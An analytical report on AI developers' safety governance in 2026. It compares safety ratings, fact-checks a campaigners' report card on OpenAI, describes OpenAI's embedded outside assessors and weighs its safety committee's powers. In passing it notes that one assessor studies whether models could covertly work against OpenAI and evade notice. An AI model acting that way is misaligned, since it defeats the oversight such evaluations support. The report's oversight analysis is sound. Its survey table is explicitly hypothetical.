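The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses much broader evidence. Its July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using research papers, news reports, test results and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged their grades.

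Only one of the governance grade's four indicators covers the company's structure and mandate, while the other three cover whistleblowing. Two developers with identical boards could therefore get different grades because one treats whistleblowers better. Whistleblowing matters to a safety board, but how a company handles it is weak evidence of the board's powers.

The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so an average can also hide disagreement. On the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, a company averages 2.0 if all seven experts give it a C, but also if three give it an A, one a C and three an F.

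The two ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI first and second on governance among the five companies they both cover, but they rank the other three in opposite orders. Stelling and colleagues' framework study scores xAI slightly ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind (16%, 15% and 12%), so a few changed scores could reorder them. The institute's panel puts Google DeepMind first of the three and gives xAI a failing grade. The ratings also draw on different evidence. xAI scored well in the framework study for its written promise to protect whistleblowers, whereas the panel could also consider how companies had behaved.

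Scores from Zach Stein-Perlman's project AI Lab Watch differ even more from the framework study's on Meta. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%, while the framework study gave them 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes firmer promises in its framework about modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary phrases. Other raters also count safety research and the documents companies publish with their models.

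The index has weaknesses. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one of the index's information-sharing indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Mistral, the French developer that came last, told AFP that the method doesn't suit companies whose models anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral had also ignored the survey, so the panel had less evidence about it. The index uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack.

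The Future of Life Institute's written recommendations are more useful than its grades for judging a safety board. The institute advises OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group. It also says that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. A journalist could raise either point directly with the company concerned.

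### A report card from campaigners

In November 2026 a campaign website, *OpenAI Report Card*, graded OpenAI's first year under its agreements with the attorneys general. It concluded that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Readers can compare several of its claims with the documents and earlier reporting.

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| Two of the Foundation's 11 directors sit only on its board | Correct |
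| OpenAI added the second one "at the last minute" | Exaggerated; Paul Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline |
| His appointment met the memorandum's requirement | Uncertain, because the memorandum calls for a "current" director |
| OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring | Wrong by the site's own account, which spreads the closures over about two years; the Superalignment team closed in 2024 |
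| The Preparedness team closed right before the Hugging Face attack | Doubtful; the *Financial Times* dated its end to late July, after the attack, and OpenAI denies disbanding it |
| The memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly | Inaccurate; it requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs |

The errors don't all favour the campaigners, since the site counts Christiano's appointment as meeting a requirement that OpenAI may not have met. The staffing error matters most because it changes who is at fault, since the company has not refused to provide analysts if the Foundation never asked for them.

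The site also criticizes OpenAI for removing "safety" from its mission statement. The mission quoted in the memorandum doesn't contain the word, but the committee kept its power to halt a release.

According to *OpenAI Report Card*, evidence from the Musk trial shows that Adam D'Angelo, who sits on the safety committee, held shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. A supplier of computing power benefits when OpenAI grows, so the committee should be able to say whether D'Angelo took part in decisions that could slow that growth.

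### What companies publish about their boards

Companies disclose much more about their governance structures than about their boards' decisions. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 90% for explaining how its governance works, OpenAI 75% and Anthropic 50%. Google DeepMind got 10% because its framework mentioned only "appropriate corporate governance bodies". None of these companies appears to publish how often its safety board met, what the board asked for, or how often management refused.

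Anthropic's stock market listing should make a little more information public, because American securities rules require listed companies to describe each year how their boards oversee risk. However, a company can satisfy these rules with a general description that leaves out what happened to any particular model.

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by 1 December. It may just be a few weeks late, but until it is published, we can't use it as evidence about the committee.

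The Not For Private Gain coalition has asked for the report to cover whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which would help show how broadly OpenAI interprets "safety and security". The coalition also asks whether the committee's contractual rights will survive a stock market listing, and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. If it doesn't, the directors might have to take advice in a dispute from lawyers who also work for the company.

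### The assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would work with its internal systems as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. The details below come from OpenAI's and Apollo's statements, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

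| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A second study, on monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
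| Transluce, which builds tools for inspecting AI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Depending on the task, assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to the researchers responsible. This is much more access than outside testers usually get, but less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

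Apollo's assessors can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for such work exist yet. Both points are fair, but an employee who wants to report something awkward probably won't want OpenAI to be told first.

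Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

These terms improve on those of a pilot last summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages, and the assessors could not independently disclose what it had removed.

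None of the four projects examines the safety committee. thezvi notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments either, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Transluce may come closest, because it and OpenAI intend to run another study, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027 that would include information on how test results inform release decisions. This information could show whether a bad result reaches the committee.

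A study of the committee itself would need different evidence: its minutes, the papers it received before each launch, and interviews with its members. The present projects could still help the committee if the assessors are allowed to report their findings directly to it, because it would then have a source of facts that management doesn't control.

### The gap, one power at a time

The table compares belief, demand, documents and practice for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. No survey has measured public beliefs about the committee's powers, so the belief column is empty. The demand column contains the closest available results, which are all about governments or outside experts rather than company boards.

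| Power | Public belief | Public demand | Written power | Observed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Unknown | Unknown for boards; 81% would let the government block a system found to pose a risk | Yes, up to a halt | Two formal requests, according to Zico Kolter; no known halt against management's wishes |
| Stop training | Unknown | Unknown for boards; between 21% and 63% chose a ban on building more powerful AI, depending on the alternative | Arguable; the contract that might settle it is unpublished | None known |
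| See all test results | Unknown | Unknown for boards; 72% want independent experts to test systems before release | Partial; it can demand reports, and its chair sees what the company's directors see | Briefings; no sign that it heard the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack |
| Hire its own staff | Unknown | Unknown | Indirect; the nonprofit can demand staff from the company | No dedicated staff publicly known |
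| Publish dissent | Unknown | Unknown | None in the published documents | None known |

The table doesn't list the 2026 training pauses as committee actions, because no public statement attributes them to the committee. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says in a 30 November essay that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, so the pause would be strong evidence of the committee's power if the committee had ordered it.

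A table for Anthropic's trust would differ most in the written column, which would show less power over releases but a broader right to information. The belief column would be just as empty.

### Which gaps need which remedy

Porter divides the auditing gap into unreasonable expectations, deficient standards and deficient performance. Each row can be divided the same way, and the result depends on exactly what people want.

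The row on delaying a release shows the smallest visible problem. The committee has the power to delay releases and has apparently used a mild form of it. If people don't know this, OpenAI can tell them. It would be unreasonable for them to expect the committee to catch every dangerous model, because no group of part-time directors could do that. There would be a failure of performance only if the committee let a model be released knowing it was too dangerous, and no public evidence shows that it did.

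The standards are deficient on training. It is reasonable to want someone outside management to be able to stop a dangerous training run, but the published documents don't clearly give the committee that right. The contract might. If it does, the gap exists partly because OpenAI hasn't told the public, and OpenAI could close it by publishing a paragraph that describes the right.

The demand that the committee see every test result is unreasonable if taken literally, because a large developer produces far more results than five directors could read. A rule that certain failures must reach the committee within a day would take little effort and fit the committee's role, so the lack of one is a deficient standard. If such a rule already existed in June 2026 and staff ignored it, the failure was one of performance by the staff, not the committee.

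Staffing looks more like deficient performance. The nonprofit can already require the company to provide staff, but nothing public shows that it has done so for the committee. It may have done so privately, or the committee's members may think the company's safety staff are enough. That view would be hard to defend after the missed warnings of June.

No published document lets committee members announce that they disagreed with a launch. Whether this standard is deficient depends on how much harm public dissent would do. A detailed dissent could reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets, and members might argue less frankly if they expected their words to be published. Publishing a yearly count of the committee's objections, and of how many management accepted, would avoid most of these problems.

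### Why a single total misleads

Averaging can hide a gap completely. Suppose a survey asked 1,000 adults whether the committee has each power and whether it should have it. The percentages in this table are invented. The third column shows whether, according to the published documents, the committee clearly holds the power in its own right.

| Power | Believe it has the power | Does it? | Belief gap | Want it to have the power | Unmet demand |
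|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | 40% | Yes | −60 | 80% | 0 |
| Stop training | 15% | Counted as no | +15 | 60% | 60 |
| See all test results | 25% | No | +25 | 85% | 85 |
| Hire its own staff | 10% | No | +10 | 70% | 70 |
| Publish dissent | 10% | No | +10 | 65% | 65 |
| Average | | | 0 | | 56 |

The belief gap is the percentage of people who think the committee has a power, minus 100 if it really does. A positive gap means people credit the committee with a power it lacks. A negative gap means people overlook a power it has, either because they think the committee lacks it or because they don't know. Unmet demand is the percentage of people who want the committee to have a power it lacks.

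The average belief gap is zero, even though 60% of these imaginary people don't realise that OpenAI's safety committee can delay a release, which is its most important power. Smaller mistakes in the other direction cancel this one out, so a journalist could wrongly report that the public has an accurate view of the committee. Averaging the gaps without their signs gives 24, which shows that people are mistaken but not whether they think the committee is stronger or weaker than it is.

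A different fault of the average for unmet demand is that it treats all five powers as equally important. Gaining the right to publish dissent would improve a committee's average by 13 points and gaining full access to test results would improve it by 17, but the access would probably do far more to help the committee stop a dangerous model. Weighting the powers could correct for this, but the result would then depend largely on the weights chosen.

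The published ratings have the same problem. Naver scored 90% for its board committee and 18% for governance overall, while Microsoft scored 10% or less for a board committee and 25% overall. Microsoft therefore ranks higher on overall governance, even though only Naver's framework gives directors the final decision.

A total can also change when public opinion and a committee's actual powers stay the same. If OpenAI published its contract and the text clearly let the committee stop training, the belief gap for that power would go from +15 to −85, and the average gap from 0 to −20. Average unmet demand would fall from 56 to 44.
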